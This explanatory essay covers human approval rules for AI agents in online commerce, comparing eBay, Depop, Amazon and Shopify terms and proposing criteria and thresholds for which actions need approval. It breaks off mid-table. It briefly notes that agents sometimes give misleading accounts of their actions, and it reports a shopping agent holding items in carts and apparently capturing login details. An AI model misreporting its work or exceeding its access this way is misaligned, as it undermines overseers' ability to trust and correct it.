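# Human approval rules for consequential AI actions: sound engineering or overbroad restriction?

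## What an approval rule is and what the dispute is about

A human approval rule requires a person to approve certain actions by an AI system before they take effect. Such a rule can appear in a marketplace's terms, a company's internal policy or a statute. Supporters see it as an ordinary safety check on software that can now spend money and change prices. Critics say it slows down useful tools, and they doubt that approvers review actions carefully.

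A shop that sells through Amazon might have 300 desk lamps, priced at $40, that have sat in Amazon's warehouse for months and will soon incur long-term storage fees. Seller Assistant, an AI program in the dashboard sellers use to run their shops, picks out the lamps and proposes cutting the price to $28. The price changes only if the seller approves. If the seller refuses or never looks, it stays at $40. Amazon described this use of the tool in September 2025, saying that the software flags slow-moving products, recommends a lower price for some of them and acts only with the seller's permission.

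A year later, *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin* (Westmoreland, 2026) announced "workflows", standing automations that watch stock and prices and respond even when the seller has logged off. *Amazon's Seller Assistant gains 24/7 pricing and restocking workflows* (Rijo, 2026) asked who approves actions taken while sellers sleep. Chris Jones, the director of Seller Assistant, partly answered this in Clubic's *Amazon laisse désormais une IA gérer une partie de la boutique*. He said that the seller sets how far each workflow may go, from only making recommendations to taking action, and that Amazon generally asks for approval when an action affects the business.

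The lamp seller can choose when to be asked for approval. The dispute over approval rules starts when someone else makes asking compulsory.

### The terms

An agent is software, usually running on a language model, that takes actions for someone, such as placing orders or changing prices. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, distinguishes agents from chatbots by their ability to act.

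A consequential action is one where a mistake would be costly, hard to undo or harmful to someone who did not choose the action. The lamp markdown is a mild case. But if the agent misplaces a decimal point and lists the lamps at $2.80, buyers may order all 300 before anyone notices, for a total of $7,560 less than the intended price. The seller can correct the price in a second, but must still either ship the orders at a loss or cancel on buyers who did nothing wrong.

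An approval step is a point at which an action waits until a person accepts or refuses it. The wait is essential. If an agent asks only after committing an irreversible action, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) counts the request as notification rather than control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* surveys commercial products in which the agent pauses, presents structured information to a person and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. The person may have more options than yes or no. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets them edit the proposed action, so a seller could answer "yes, but at $32".

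An approval rule is a contract term, company policy or law that makes an approval step compulsory for stated actions. eBay's ban on ordering flows without human review is a real example. A simpler, invented example, the sample rule, says that a person must approve any automated price change of more than 25% within 24 hours. Under the sample rule, the lamp markdown of 30% would have to wait for approval, whatever the seller chose in the settings.

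### Four arrangements that people confuse

Much of the argument goes wrong because "human in the loop" has several meanings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three traditions. In aviation, the person is there to prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the person authorizes consequential actions. In machine learning, the person supplies feedback that engineers use to train the system. Approval rules belong to the second tradition, but people often defend or attack them with examples from the other two.

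The arrangements differ in what happens to the lamp price while the seller is asleep.

If the agent needs approval before each action and the person doesn't respond, the proposal sits in a queue and the price stays at $40. The agent's inaction is both the rule's protection and its drawback.

Supervision with power to interrupt reverses that default, so the price drops to $28 unless someone stops it. This works only if the supervisor can actually stop the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for people to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, using controls the agent cannot tamper with. One supervisor can watch far more actions than one approver can decide on, but if the supervisor is asleep, harmful actions go ahead. Some products combine the two arrangements. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works through a web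 browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and required the user to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email.

With review afterwards, the price drops first and the seller reads the log in the morning. European law already uses this arrangement for content moderation. Verfassungsblog (2025) cites provisions in the Digital Services Act and the copyright directive under which software may make the first decision about a post or video and qualified staff get involved only later. This suits decisions that can be reversed. A platform can restore a video it removed by mistake, but the seller can't get back lamps that have already shipped at $2.80.

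Platform permission is the site owner's consent to an agent's access, and it is separate from approval of individual actions. It determines whether the agent may change prices at all. According to *Can My Amazon Agency Still Access My Seller Central?*, a guide for sellers by the marketing agency Netpeak, since August 2026 Amazon has decided which roles an outside service provider may hold, and the seller then authorizes the provider separately. Neither decision concerns any particular markdown. An agent with full permission may therefore change a thousand prices without human review, and a seller's approval of every change doesn't give an agent the right to use the site.

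Real systems blur these distinctions. If an agent finishes a batch of price changes and shows them together, the seller is approving them if they haven't taken effect and reviewing them afterwards if they have. Amazon's *Price Adjustment Automation Workflows Guide* tells developers of repricing software to use "the enrolled rules to confirm the price change with the seller". That could mean asking the seller each time or checking the change against rules the seller set earlier. The second would be advance authorization, which is approval beforehand for a class of actions within stated limits.

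### The case for approval rules

Supporters begin with practices that hardly anyone disputes. Many companies require two signatures on a large payment, and many software teams require a second engineer to read each change before it reaches customers. These checks make sense even when the first person is competent and honest. If a second person, working independently, catches half of the first one's mistakes, only half get through, and that is worth some delay when a mistake can't be undone.

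Agents arguably need such a check more than people do. The flexibility that makes them useful also means, as Mitchell and colleagues argue, that no one can list and test all their possible sequences of actions before release. Nor can an owner rely on the agent's own report, since agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did. Somebody therefore has to assess the action while the system is running. Even Jones, whose job is to get sellers to trust Amazon's assistant, told Clubic that AI remains unpredictable by nature. *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira*, a page from the project-management software company Atlassian, presents the engineering view that human control over consequential decisions is part of designing a reliable system, and that firms should not treat it as a temporary aid to drop once the model improves.

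Those are reasons to have an approval step, but the argument for a *rule* is about the firms that would skip one. Suppose one lamp seller has a person check each large price change, while a competitor lets its agent reprice within seconds and wins the sale. When the competitor's agent makes a mistake, other people bear part of the harm, including buyers whose orders are cancelled, rivals whose software matched the mistaken price, and the marketplace that has to handle the complaints. Each seller then has a reason to drop the check, even if all of them would prefer a market in which everyone kept it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes the same point about AI safety in general. It holds that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not suffice without stronger incentives and accountability. A rule changes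 the incentive to skip the check, and it also binds careful firms when they are in a hurry.

### The case against

Critics can accept the case for two signatures but reply that approving an agent's actions rarely resembles signing a large payment. A finance director may countersign twice a week, while an agent's owner may face dozens of prompts in an afternoon. Users keep approving prompts so the agent can continue, and they stop paying attention to what they approve, a pattern that Mitchell and colleagues, among others, call approval fatigue. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, has a similar effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper mostly about much larger dangers, lists what a reviewer needs for a review to be worth much: usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the authority to intervene and a way to change what happens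 next. Without those, approval becomes largely a formality. Critics argue that such an approval may be worse than none, because everyone else becomes less careful and the person who clicked takes the blame.

Westmoreland reports that sellers accept Seller Assistant's recommendations more than 90% of the time. One would expect a rate that high if the recommendations were good, but also if sellers accepted them without reading them.

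Approval rules can also cause delays. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that even effective oversight can impose significant burdens and undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is that it operates on its own. For example, an agent that has to wait until eight in the morning for approval to respond to a rival's midnight price cut is little more useful to its owner than an email alert.

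The critics also propose automatic limits as an alternative. If the lamp seller had set a price floor of $20, software could have blocked the $2.80 listing every time, without depending on a person who might be tired or asleep. Someone has to choose the right number in advance, but the critics would say that any sensible approval rule requires this too.

The critics' last complaint is about wording. Taken literally, a clause against "automated actions without human review" covers harmless programs, such as a script that ends a sale at midnight or one that lowers a stock count after each order. Vague wording also lets whoever enforces the rule decide what it covers, and critics suspect enforcers of acting in their own interest. Amazon supplies its own agent and also sets the conditions for others. According to NDTV Profit's *Amazon Upgrades Seller Assistant With AI Automation*, outside AI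 agents that connect through Amazon's new plugin may adjust prices subject to approval. A company in that position might benefit from rules that slow down other companies' products.

The two camps share more premises than their tone suggests. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people review agents poorly and that the work itself makes them worse at it. Yet they conclude that developers and employers should support reviewers properly rather than remove them. The camps do disagree about whether that support can make reviewers good enough at a justifiable expense, and whether firms would provide it without being forced to.

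### From design choice to compulsory rule

A seller who requires approval before an AI changes lamp prices is making a design choice. The seller knows the margins, sees how many approval prompts arrive, and can turn the step off at any time. An approval rule imposes that step on everyone it covers, including people its author did not anticipate.

The effect of the sample rule depends on the shop. A furniture maker who changes a price twice a month will hardly notice it. A bakery that halves the price of its leftover bread at six every evening must have a person approve the same cut each time, and on a busy day the bread goes stale while the request waits. The rule does not protect an electronics dealer on a 5% margin from an agent that takes 20% off the entire catalogue, which could ruin the business. An agent can also stay under the threshold by cutting a price by 24% a day, and after three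 days the product sells for 44% of its original price.

The seller's own setting can be rough, since only the seller has to live with it, but a rule needs a definite line so that outsiders can tell whether someone crossed it. Outsiders can most easily check that an approval button existed and that somebody pressed it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns against judging oversight by the presence of such a button, and proposes measuring detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental load and recovery. A firm can do that with its own staff, but a rule-writer who wants the same has to write those measures into the rule and find someone to inspect them.

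Some approval rules are easier to change than others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* favours relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, and Clubic reports that Amazon intends to give its assistant more latitude as sellers come to trust it. A firm can change its own rule as soon as it has such evidence, but a contract term stays the same until someone amends it.

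Some public bodies have chosen softer instruments, perhaps for these reasons. In a checklist on human intervention, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) advises that oversight should suit its context and the level of risk, with lighter approaches where the risk is low. Singapore's framework for agents, which its digital ministry announced in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), is guidance that recommends measures and calls on organisations to define for themselves the points at which a person must approve. This leaves the decision to firms, which may know their own business best but may also prefer not to bother with approvals.

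Anyone who judges or drafts an approval rule therefore has to answer several questions, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

1. What does the text require, of whom, and at what moment? "Human review" alone could mean approval, supervision or a look at the log next week.
2. Which actions are consequential enough to stop for?
3. For those actions, is the harm that an approval step would prevent worth the reviewers' time and the delay?
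4. Will the reviewers catch the wrong actions, given how many they see and what they are shown?
5. Could an automatic limit, a way to undo the action or advance authorization give the same protection for less?
6. Whose approval counts: the seller's, the customer's, the agent developer's or the platform's?
7. Is the rule overbroad, in the everyday sense that it covers many actions which do not cause the harm it is meant to prevent?

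## Reading what marketplace rules require

On January 20, 2026, eBay posted a new User Agreement, the contract that all its buyers and sellers accept. It took effect on February 20 for people who had agreed to an earlier version. Under the new agreement, a person's approval of an order is not enough to let an AI agent shop on eBay, though the clause mentioning software that places orders "without human review" could easily suggest otherwise. Other marketplaces use similar words, so the clause merits a close reading.

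### eBay's clause before and after

Liz Morton's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* (2026) prints the old and new wording side by side. The old clause barred users from using any robot, spider, scraper, data-mining tool or "other automated means to access our Services for any purpose" without eBay's "prior express permission". The new clause keeps all of this and adds three examples of automated means in brackets. These are buy-for-me agents, which complete a purchase on a shopper's behalf; LLM-driven bots, which run on a large language model; and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review". An end-to-end flow handles the whole purchase, from search to payment.

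A user therefore breaks the clause by using automated means to access eBay without eBay's prior express permission. This applies to any purpose, including buying a watch, comparing prices or counting listings.

The examples don't change that test. eBay introduces them with "including, without limitation", a standard legal phrase meaning that the examples don't narrow the general words around them. The clause would cover the same software without the bracketed text. eBay's email to users described the change as clarifying that its anti-scraping ban also includes bots used for AI. If that is right, a buy-for-me agent already needed permission in 2025, and the new words mostly make this harder to dispute.

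### Why adding a reviewer is not enough

Suppose a shopper wants a second-hand watch and would like some help from AI. She could go about it in at least four ways.

1. An agent searches eBay, picks a watch and pays for it.
2. An agent searches eBay and fills the cart, then shows the order to the shopper, who reads it carefully and presses the button.
3. An agent that has eBay's permission picks a watch and pays, and nobody looks at the order first.
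4. The shopper finds a watch herself, pastes the description into a chatbot, asks whether the price is fair and then buys it.

The first case breaks the clause. So does the second, because the agent accessed eBay by automated means before the shopper saw anything. The third complies, unless eBay made human review a condition of its permission. The fourth also complies, since no software visited eBay on her behalf. Each case depends on whether software accessed the site and whether eBay had agreed to it. Whether a person looked at the order doesn't settle the matter. The clause mainly requires the platform's permission, even though it reads like an approval rule.

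On this reading, eBay's phrase "without human review" still makes it plain that a particular kind of software falls under the ban. But naming one banned thing doesn't permit its opposite. A café sign reading "no outside food, including hot meals" doesn't allow people to bring sandwiches. Grammatically, "without human review" could qualify only the ordering flows, or also the agents and bots listed before them. The difference might matter in some dispute, but "other automated means" would cover the agent in the second case either way.

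An approval rule would need different wording, such as "No software may complete an order until a person has seen the item, the total price and the delivery terms and has accepted them." This rule would allow the second case and forbid the third, the opposite of what eBay's wording does. It would also give eBay no control over agents that only browse.

### Where else the phrase appears

eBay had used the phrase before in its robots.txt file, a plain text file in which a website's owner gives instructions to automated visitors. Modern Retail's *EBay adds new AI agent policy to its website* (2025) describes a new "Robot & Agent Policy" there, which prohibits automated scraping and the same three kinds of software. That sentence has no general ban on automation around it. Taken alone, it might leave room for an ordering flow in which a person reviews the order, although it also prohibits buy-for-me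 agents and LLM-driven bots without any such qualification.

Other lines in eBay's instructions close most of that gap. Maruccia (2026), in *eBay bans AI agents from shopping, but hints at future approved bots*, quotes one as "Checkouts are strictly for human users". According to CX Network's *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist* (2026), the instructions for eBay's shopping-cart pages bar every automated agent except Google's shopping bot. This exception depends on eBay's choice of partner and has no evident connection to whether a shopper checks the cart.

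A robots.txt file can't physically keep anyone out, as Maruccia notes, and users don't agree to it. The User Agreement is a contract, but it already barred automated access without permission, so the added phrase only made explicit a ban that users had already accepted. EcommerceBytes' *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision* reports that the robots.txt file names companies such as Perplexity and Anthropic, while the email and the new agreement don't single out any agent.

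The clause is also spreading to Depop, the second-hand fashion marketplace that eBay bought in 2026. Depop's new terms for US users, effective January 1, 2027, contain almost the same words (Morton, 2026, *Depop Adds AI Agent Restrictions, Arbitration & Class Action Waiver*). Depop already prohibited bots and other third-party software, so here too the examples make an existing ban more explicit. Its terms for the rest of the world don't include these examples.

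Depop did exempt one kind of software by name. Sellers may use outside cross-listing tools, which post the same item on several marketplaces, provided they follow Depop's terms, promptly remove items that sell elsewhere and take responsibility if an item sells twice. If a jacket listed on three sites sells twice, the seller owes a refund to the buyer who doesn't receive it. Depop manages that risk by making sellers responsible for the error, without requiring anyone to approve each listing.

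### eBay's reasons and its practice

eBay told CX Network that its rules "keep interactions predictable and safe". It said this allows the company to protect buyers and sellers, apply safeguards and usage limits, and keep the service reliable. E-Commerce Times received the same statement and pointed out that AI companies can still gain access if eBay approves them first.

The statement is too general to test. eBay gave no example of an agent ordering the wrong item and no estimate of what such orders cost. Some of the reasons fit a permission requirement better than an approval rule. If an agent loads 5,000 pages to find one watch, the site carries the same load whether or not the shopper later reviews the order. A usage limit addresses this, but eBay has to know which visitors are agents to apply one.

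Agents can also cause harm without buying anything. Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*, reports that journalists at The Verge found a way to use Muse, Meta's shopping agent, to hold listings on The RealReal, a second-hand designer goods site. The agent kept adding items to a user's cart. A rule that only required approval of orders would not have applied, because the agent hadn't placed an order.

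eBay's practice is looser than its text in some respects. In November 2026, Apetrei reports, eBay blocked Muse from browsing at least some of the time. One user had spent several weeks having it compile a daily digest of watches for sale, with prices, links and notes on condition. This agent wasn't ordering anything. A spokesperson then clarified that there was no blanket ban and that eBay permits AI search, discovery and some agent-assisted navigation in line with its policies. She said that eBay blocks unauthorized scraping, including the collection of data to train models, when it detects it. The company didn't explain why Muse had lost access.

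The clause covers any automated access without prior express permission, but the spokesperson described some agent activity as acceptable. A cautious developer of such a digest would therefore want that permission in writing. The developer should also check the current text, since eBay reissued the whole agreement effective June 28, 2026 (Value Added Resource, *eBay User Agreement Update June 2026*, 2026).

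The agent clause has no penalty of its own. eBay's general conduct rules, in the version on its Malaysian site, list content removal, a warning, activity restrictions and account suspension as possible responses, and they let eBay be more lenient when it sees fit. A shopper whose agent fetched ten pages has broken the same clause as one whose agent fetched ten million, so any difference in how eBay treats them depends largely on how it uses that discretion.

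### Amazon's agreement with sellers

Amazon took a different approach in its contract with sellers, the Business Solutions Agreement. The changes announced in Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* require AI agents to clearly identify themselves as automated systems, comply with a new Agent Policy at all times, and stop accessing Amazon's services if Amazon asks. Amazon may also restrict their access in certain cases. A seller who keeps using the selling services after March 4 accepts the changes.

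Amazon's announcement doesn't mention human approval. An agent that identifies itself properly and then lists the 300 desk lamps at $2.80 while the seller sleeps has met the first duty, and the third doesn't arise unless Amazon has told it to stop. eBay's clause bans agents unless eBay permits them, whereas Amazon's announcement describes conditions under which agents may operate and a right to block them. The headline of EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Banned AI Agents From Its Seller Platform* (2026) is therefore misleading, although the article's summary of the changes is more accurate. The summary places the agent provisions in section 19 of the agreement and a separate ban on using Amazon's materials to train or improve AI models in section 4.2. The training ban might cause more trouble than the agent provisions for a company whose repricing software learns from Amazon data.

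The duty to comply with the Agent Policy is the hardest to assess because it makes a separate document part of the contract. The announcement doesn't list what the policy contains, and the first seller to reply complained that the link to it led to the wrong page. Someone checking whether a repricing tool complies would have to read both the agreement and the policy, and check the policy again later, since a duty to comply "at all times" presumably covers later versions.

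Digital Applied, a consultancy, publishes a secondhand guide that describes the policy as a set of provisions governing automated systems that act for sellers. If those provisions required a person to authorize large price changes, they would be a true approval rule, and the lamp markdown from $40 to $28 might have to wait for approval. Amazon's announcement contains no such requirement and no thresholds. A seller who redesigned a shop's pricing around a threshold found only in a secondhand guide could be following a restriction that doesn't exist, but it would also be risky to assume there is no threshold without checking the policy.

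### How far does "automated software" reach?

Sellers who replied to Amazon's announcement spotted a problem with its scope. One used software to collect pending orders and send tracking numbers back to Amazon. This seller wrote that the changes seemed to be about AI, but that "automated software" could be broad enough to cover a program that regularly requests new orders. The seller also asked whether Amazon had told the software providers, who would have to do most of the work. Another used GETIDA, a service that pursues reimbursements from Amazon for sellers, and asked whether such services would count as agents.

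A few forum posts don't show what most sellers think, but these questions are good, and the announcement doesn't resolve them. In it, Amazon says it will add requirements for "automated software or AI agents", but the sentence introducing the three duties refers to "All AI agents". An order-collecting script with no AI in it appears to fit the first description but not the second. EcomCrew takes the duties to cover all automated systems. PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* also applies the policy to any automated software or AI agent that accesses Amazon's services, and notes that the agreement gains a formal definition of "Agent". Lawyers would start from that definition, since a defined term in a contract normally prevails over a loose description in a forum post.

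The importance of this uncertainty depends on the duty attached to the definition. Suppose the order-collecting script does count as an agent, and the shop receives 200 orders a day. A programmer can make the script identify itself by adding a label once. If the same broad definition came with an approval step, someone would have to accept 200 requests a day to read orders that customers had already placed, with no sensible reason to refuse any of them. A drafter can therefore be fairly relaxed about a definition when the duty takes little work, but has to look at it again before attaching a more burdensome duty.

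Other replies were angrier. One seller complained that Amazon collects prices from other websites and lists their products, while sellers can't scrape their own Amazon listings to check for Amazon's errors. The seller objects to unequal access rights, which requiring approval for each action wouldn't address.

### Amazon's terms for shoppers' agents

Amazon's Conditions of Use, a separate contract with shoppers, include a set of Agent Terms. ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' terms, quotes them from a version dated May 5, 2026. An agent must put "Agent/" and its name in the user agent string, a label that software sends with every request for a web page. It can't disguise itself by imitating the speed of human typing or by completing CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from software. It must truthfully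 answer any question on the site about whether it is a human or a computer. It must also respect any measures Amazon uses to block or limit agents, and stay away altogether if Amazon has asked it to.

These requirements concern honesty about what is visiting the site, and none of them requires a person to approve a purchase. According to ConductAtlas, the terms cover both semi-autonomous and autonomous action. An agent that waits for the shopper's approval before paying would probably count as semi-autonomous. If so, it would have to identify itself on every page request even if the shopper checked every order.

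Amazon enforced its Conditions of Use against Meta's Muse agent on September 20, 2026. Shoppers who sent the agent to Amazon saw a notice that continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violated terms they had accepted. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) lists Amazon's three reasons: Meta hadn't told Amazon that Muse would access its store, the agent didn't identify itself, and it appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Amazon didn't cite unreviewed or mistaken purchases, and a shopper who confirmed every order would have seen the same notice.

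The article also notes that the Conditions of Use are an agreement with the shopper, and that Meta isn't a party to them. This fits an August ruling in Amazon's case against Perplexity that the shopper is the one who accesses the site. But it makes the identification duty odd, because a shopper who can easily comply with a rule to review orders before payment has no practical way to change the label that Meta's software sends. Anyone who writes a rule for agents should ask whether the person it binds can do what it requires.

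Amazon couldn't have used robots.txt here. The file names each program and lists the pages it may fetch. Search Engine Journal counted 100 entries in Amazon's file that block a program from the entire site, but Meta had published no name for Muse, so Amazon had nothing to enter. The format also can't make access depend on whether a person has reviewed the program's order. A site owner who wants that condition has to put it in a comment, a contract or the checkout software.

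Amazon's practice seems stricter than its Agent Terms suggest. The terms set rules for agents that use Amazon, but Apetrei reports that the company blocks outside agents from browsing and shopping entirely. eBay's contract broadly bans agents, but the company shows some tolerance in practice. A developer who read only the contract would misjudge what either marketplace allows.

### Shopify's final review step

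Shopify, whose software runs online shops for other businesses, wrote the sentence that comes closest to an approval rule. In July 2025 it added a statement to its merchants' default robots.txt file. Modern Retail's *Shopify quietly sets boundaries for AI agents on merchant sites* (2025) quotes the statement as disallowing automated scraping, buy-for-me agents and "any end-to-end flow that completes payment without a final review step". Shopifreaks' *Shopify & Amazon block agentic AI bots and begin the war* (2025) reproduces a fuller version, which opens with "Checkouts are for humans" and directs legitimate developers to Checkout Kit, Shopify's official tool for building a checkout into other software.

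The part about payment is structured as an approval rule, because it requires something to happen before a specific action, completing a payment. An agent that found a pair of shoes, filled in the address and stopped at the final page would comply with this part, though the separate wording on buy-for-me agents might still prohibit it.

The quotations differ slightly. Retail TouchPoints' *Shopify Adds Guardrails to Control Agentic Purchases* has "permits payment without a final human review step", while Modern Retail and Shopifreaks have "completes payment" and "a final review step". Without "human", a developer could argue that a second program comparing the order with the shopper's instructions counts as a review. The heading about checkouts being for humans counts against that argument, but a drafter would do better to include "human" in the rule itself.

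The statement was firmly worded but had little legal force. Ilya Grigorik, a senior engineer at Shopify, wrote that it "doesn't add or remove any rules for bots or agents" and described it as a comment for curious humans that points to Checkout Kit. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an independent analyst, told Modern Retail that merchants could in theory override the file. He read the statement as a note to developers who might try to automate checkout on Shopify's shops. Retail TouchPoints, by contrast, described the statement as new rules.

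Shopify has since become more welcoming to AI agents. By November 2026, according to Apetrei, it had opened a catalogue of a billion listings so that shoppers could set up agents to buy for them. The 2025 statement therefore shows how Shopify worded a review requirement, but it does not reliably indicate what Shopify's checkout software does now.

### Approval as a product feature

Sellers encounter approval most directly in software settings. On September 23, 2026, Amazon announced the Seller Assistant workflows and the Selling Partner plugin, which connects outside AI agents to a seller's account. A workflow set only to recommend leaves the lamps at $40 until the seller accepts the change, while one set to act can cut the price at three in the morning because the seller authorized it in advance. Jones's statement that Amazon generally asks for approval when an action affects the business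 leaves unclear which actions need approval, because almost anything a pricing workflow does affects the business in some way.

A setting also works differently from a contract term. If the software holds a price change until the seller accepts it, an agent using that software can't skip the step. A contract only sets out what people may do, so the marketplace has to notice a violation and respond to it, perhaps after the lamps have shipped. A contract can, however, cover tools that the marketplace didn't build. A repricing program that reaches the seller's account by another route bypasses the workflow's approval button, but the seller is still bound by the Business Solutions Agreement.

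The plugin falls somewhere between the two. NDTV Profit reported that outside agents using it may adjust prices subject to approval. That step is a convenience if sellers can turn it off. If they can't, Amazon has imposed an approval rule through its software that a search of the contract wouldn't reveal. Finding out which approvals a marketplace requires therefore means trying the product as well as reading the terms.

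One company can have both kinds of approval. CX Network describes a 2024 eBay tool that turns batches of photographs into listings, with suggested titles and categories for the seller to approve. eBay's clause on automated access doesn't mention that kind of approval. Depop brings the two somewhat closer together. Morton notes that its agreement makes sellers responsible for checking the accuracy of what its AI listing tools generate. If the software describes a polyester coat as wool and the seller posts the description without reading it, Depop can cite that term.

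The table compares the rules, with the workflow setting included for contrast.

| Rule | Who is bound | What triggers it | Whose consent is needed | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eBay User Agreement, from February 20, 2026 | People who accept the agreement | Any automated access to eBay, for any purpose | eBay's, in advance | Under eBay's general rules, a warning, restrictions or suspension |
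| Depop's US terms, from January 1, 2027 | US users | Automated access; cross-listing tools stay allowed on conditions | Depop's, in advance | No special penalty in the clause that Morton quotes |
| Amazon's seller agreement, from March 4, 2026 | Sellers, who depend on their software providers to comply | An AI agent's access to Amazon's services, and possibly that of other automated software | No approval of single actions in the announcement; Amazon can tell an agent to stop | Amazon may restrict access |
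| Amazon's Agent Terms for shoppers, version of May 5, 2026 | The shopper | Autonomous or semi-autonomous software using Amazon | Amazon can refuse any agent | Blocking and possible loss of the account, according to ConductAtlas |
| Shopify's robots.txt statement, July 2025 | Nobody new, since Shopify called it a comment | Completing a payment without a final review step, among other things | The reviewer's, presumably the shopper | No penalty in the statement |
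| Seller Assistant workflow setting, from September 23, 2026 | Nobody; the seller chooses it | An action that the seller has set to wait | The seller's | No breach arises; the action waits |

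## Choosing which actions need approval

The marketplace rules give a drafter little help in choosing which actions should require human approval. Shopify's statement singles out completing a payment, while Amazon's test of whether an action affects the business covers almost every action.

OpenAI had to make this choice for Operator, its browser agent. It sorted tasks by how much harm they could do to the user or others and how easily someone could reverse a bad outcome, according to its *Operator System Card*. Buying the wrong pair of shoes would only annoy the user, but OpenAI still decided that completing a purchase needed safeguards. Harm and reversibility are sensible criteria to start with, but a shop also needs to separate its own losses from harm to outsiders, and to consider how soon somebody would notice an error and how unusual the action is for the account.

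### Five criteria

Many actions can be left off the approval list because they could cause only a small loss. Whoever drafts the rule has to classify an action before anyone knows whether it is wrong, so the loss to consider is the cost of a plausible mistake. An agent that reorders stock usually gets the quantity right, but if it orders 500 kettles instead of 50, at $18 each, the shop owes $9,000 instead of $900.

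The next factor is whether the seller can undo the action. A seller can correct a product description at any time but may never recover a refund paid to the wrong customer. Orders fall in between, because the seller can usually cancel them until the parcel leaves. A seller who packs parcels at nine each morning therefore has all night to correct a price before any overnight orders ship, while one whose warehouse ships within the hour has an hour at most.

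How soon someone notices an error depends partly on what kind it is. An attentive seller may spot a price that is too low within minutes because orders rush in, while the lack of orders from a price that is too high can look like a slow week. If an agent enters the wrong bank account, the shop runs normally until a payout fails to arrive.

These three criteria combine into a rough estimate:

Final loss = loss per hour × hours until someone stops it − what the seller can recover

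Suppose the 300 lamps go on sale at $2.80 instead of $28, and buyers take 60 an hour. The seller loses $25.20 on each sale, which comes to $1,512 an hour and $7,560 when the lamps sell out after five hours. Cancelling every order before dispatch would recover nearly all of that. An approval step is most useful when losses mount quickly and the seller can't recover them. If losses build slowly, checking the log the next morning prevents nearly as much loss.

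Harm to outsiders needs its own criterion because the seller's accounts may not show it. If an agent leaves the peanut warning out when it copies a snack listing, the seller risks a $5 sale, but a buyer with an allergy, who didn't choose to use the agent, could end up in hospital. Harm to outsiders is also the strongest reason for a compulsory rule, since a seller who bears the whole loss already has a good reason to be careful.

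Finally, an action may be unusual for the account. A $400 refund should attract attention in a shop whose refunds average $20, because it suggests a mistake or an intruder. But unusual actions are often harmless, such as a shop's first Christmas sale, and a shop that opened last week has little history to compare against. This criterion works better for adjusting a threshold than as a trigger alone.

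### Sorting six common actions

The table applies the criteria to an ordinary shop like the lamp seller's. Other shops might reasonably sort some of the actions differently.

| Action | Plausible loss | Can the seller undo it? | When would someone notice? | Who else might suffer? | How unusual is it? | Approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock update | Some missed or cancelled sales | Yes, for future orders | Within days | Buyers whose orders the seller can't fill | Routine | No |
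| Small price change | A few percent of sales | Yes, for future orders | Within days | Hardly anyone | Routine | No, but count repeated changes |
| Large price change | Much of the stock's value | Not after dispatch | Minutes if too low, weeks if too high | Buyers whose orders the seller cancels | Varies by shop | Above a threshold |
| Bulk listing | One error copied many times | Yes, until items sell | After the first complaints | Buyers who relied on a wrong description | Rare in most shops | Once for each batch |
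| Refund | The amount paid | With difficulty | At the next check of the accounts | Hardly anyone | Routine if small | Above an amount |
| Change of bank details | All payouts until someone notices | With difficulty | When a payout goes missing | Possibly staff and suppliers the shop can't pay | Very rare | Always |

The change of bank details is the easiest case for requiring approval. The possible loss is large and hard to recover, nobody notices it for days, and a shop may make the change only once in several years. Few critics of approval rules would object to the wait.

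Stock updates are hard to classify. An agent that records 3,000 lamps instead of 300 could force the seller to cancel hundreds of buyers' orders. But a busy shop's stock count changes after every sale, and a person asked to approve "299" and then "298" would have nothing to judge. A drafter could exempt routine updates and require approval only when the count rises sharply without a delivery.

Whether each approval request covers one action or a batch also matters. Suppose an agent prepares 200 listings from one supplier's spreadsheet and converts every size from inches to centimetres incorrectly. Each listing carries only a small risk, but the whole batch can produce a month of returns. One request for the batch, with several listings open for inspection, suits that risk better than 200 separate requests.

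### Where the sample rule's threshold fails

The sample rule's limit of 25% within 24 hours could apply to each change separately or to a product's total change over that period, and the two readings give different results.

Suppose an agent raises the $40 lamp by 6% four times in one day. Each change is well below 25%, so a rule that checks each one separately would not catch any of them. Together they raise the price by 26.2% (1.06⁴ ≈ 1.262), to $50.50. Software that added the four percentages would also miss the rise, because they total only 24%. The rule should compare the proposed price with the price 24 hours earlier.

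The same threshold also delays changes that hardly matter. A 30% clearance cut on a $4 phone case takes $1.20 off the price. If the shop has 20 left, it can give up at most $24, yet a person still has to approve the cut.

A dollar threshold avoids that problem. For example, the shop could multiply the change in price by the number of items in stock and require approval when the result is above $1,000. It can apply this threshold to each change or to the day's total across all its products. The next table shows the results of both options, and of both readings of the 25% threshold, in six cases.

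| Case | Over 25% in one change | Over 25% for one product in a day | Over $1,000 in one change | Over $1,000 across the shop in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rises of 6% in a day on 300 lamps at $40 | Passes | Stops | Passes | Stops |
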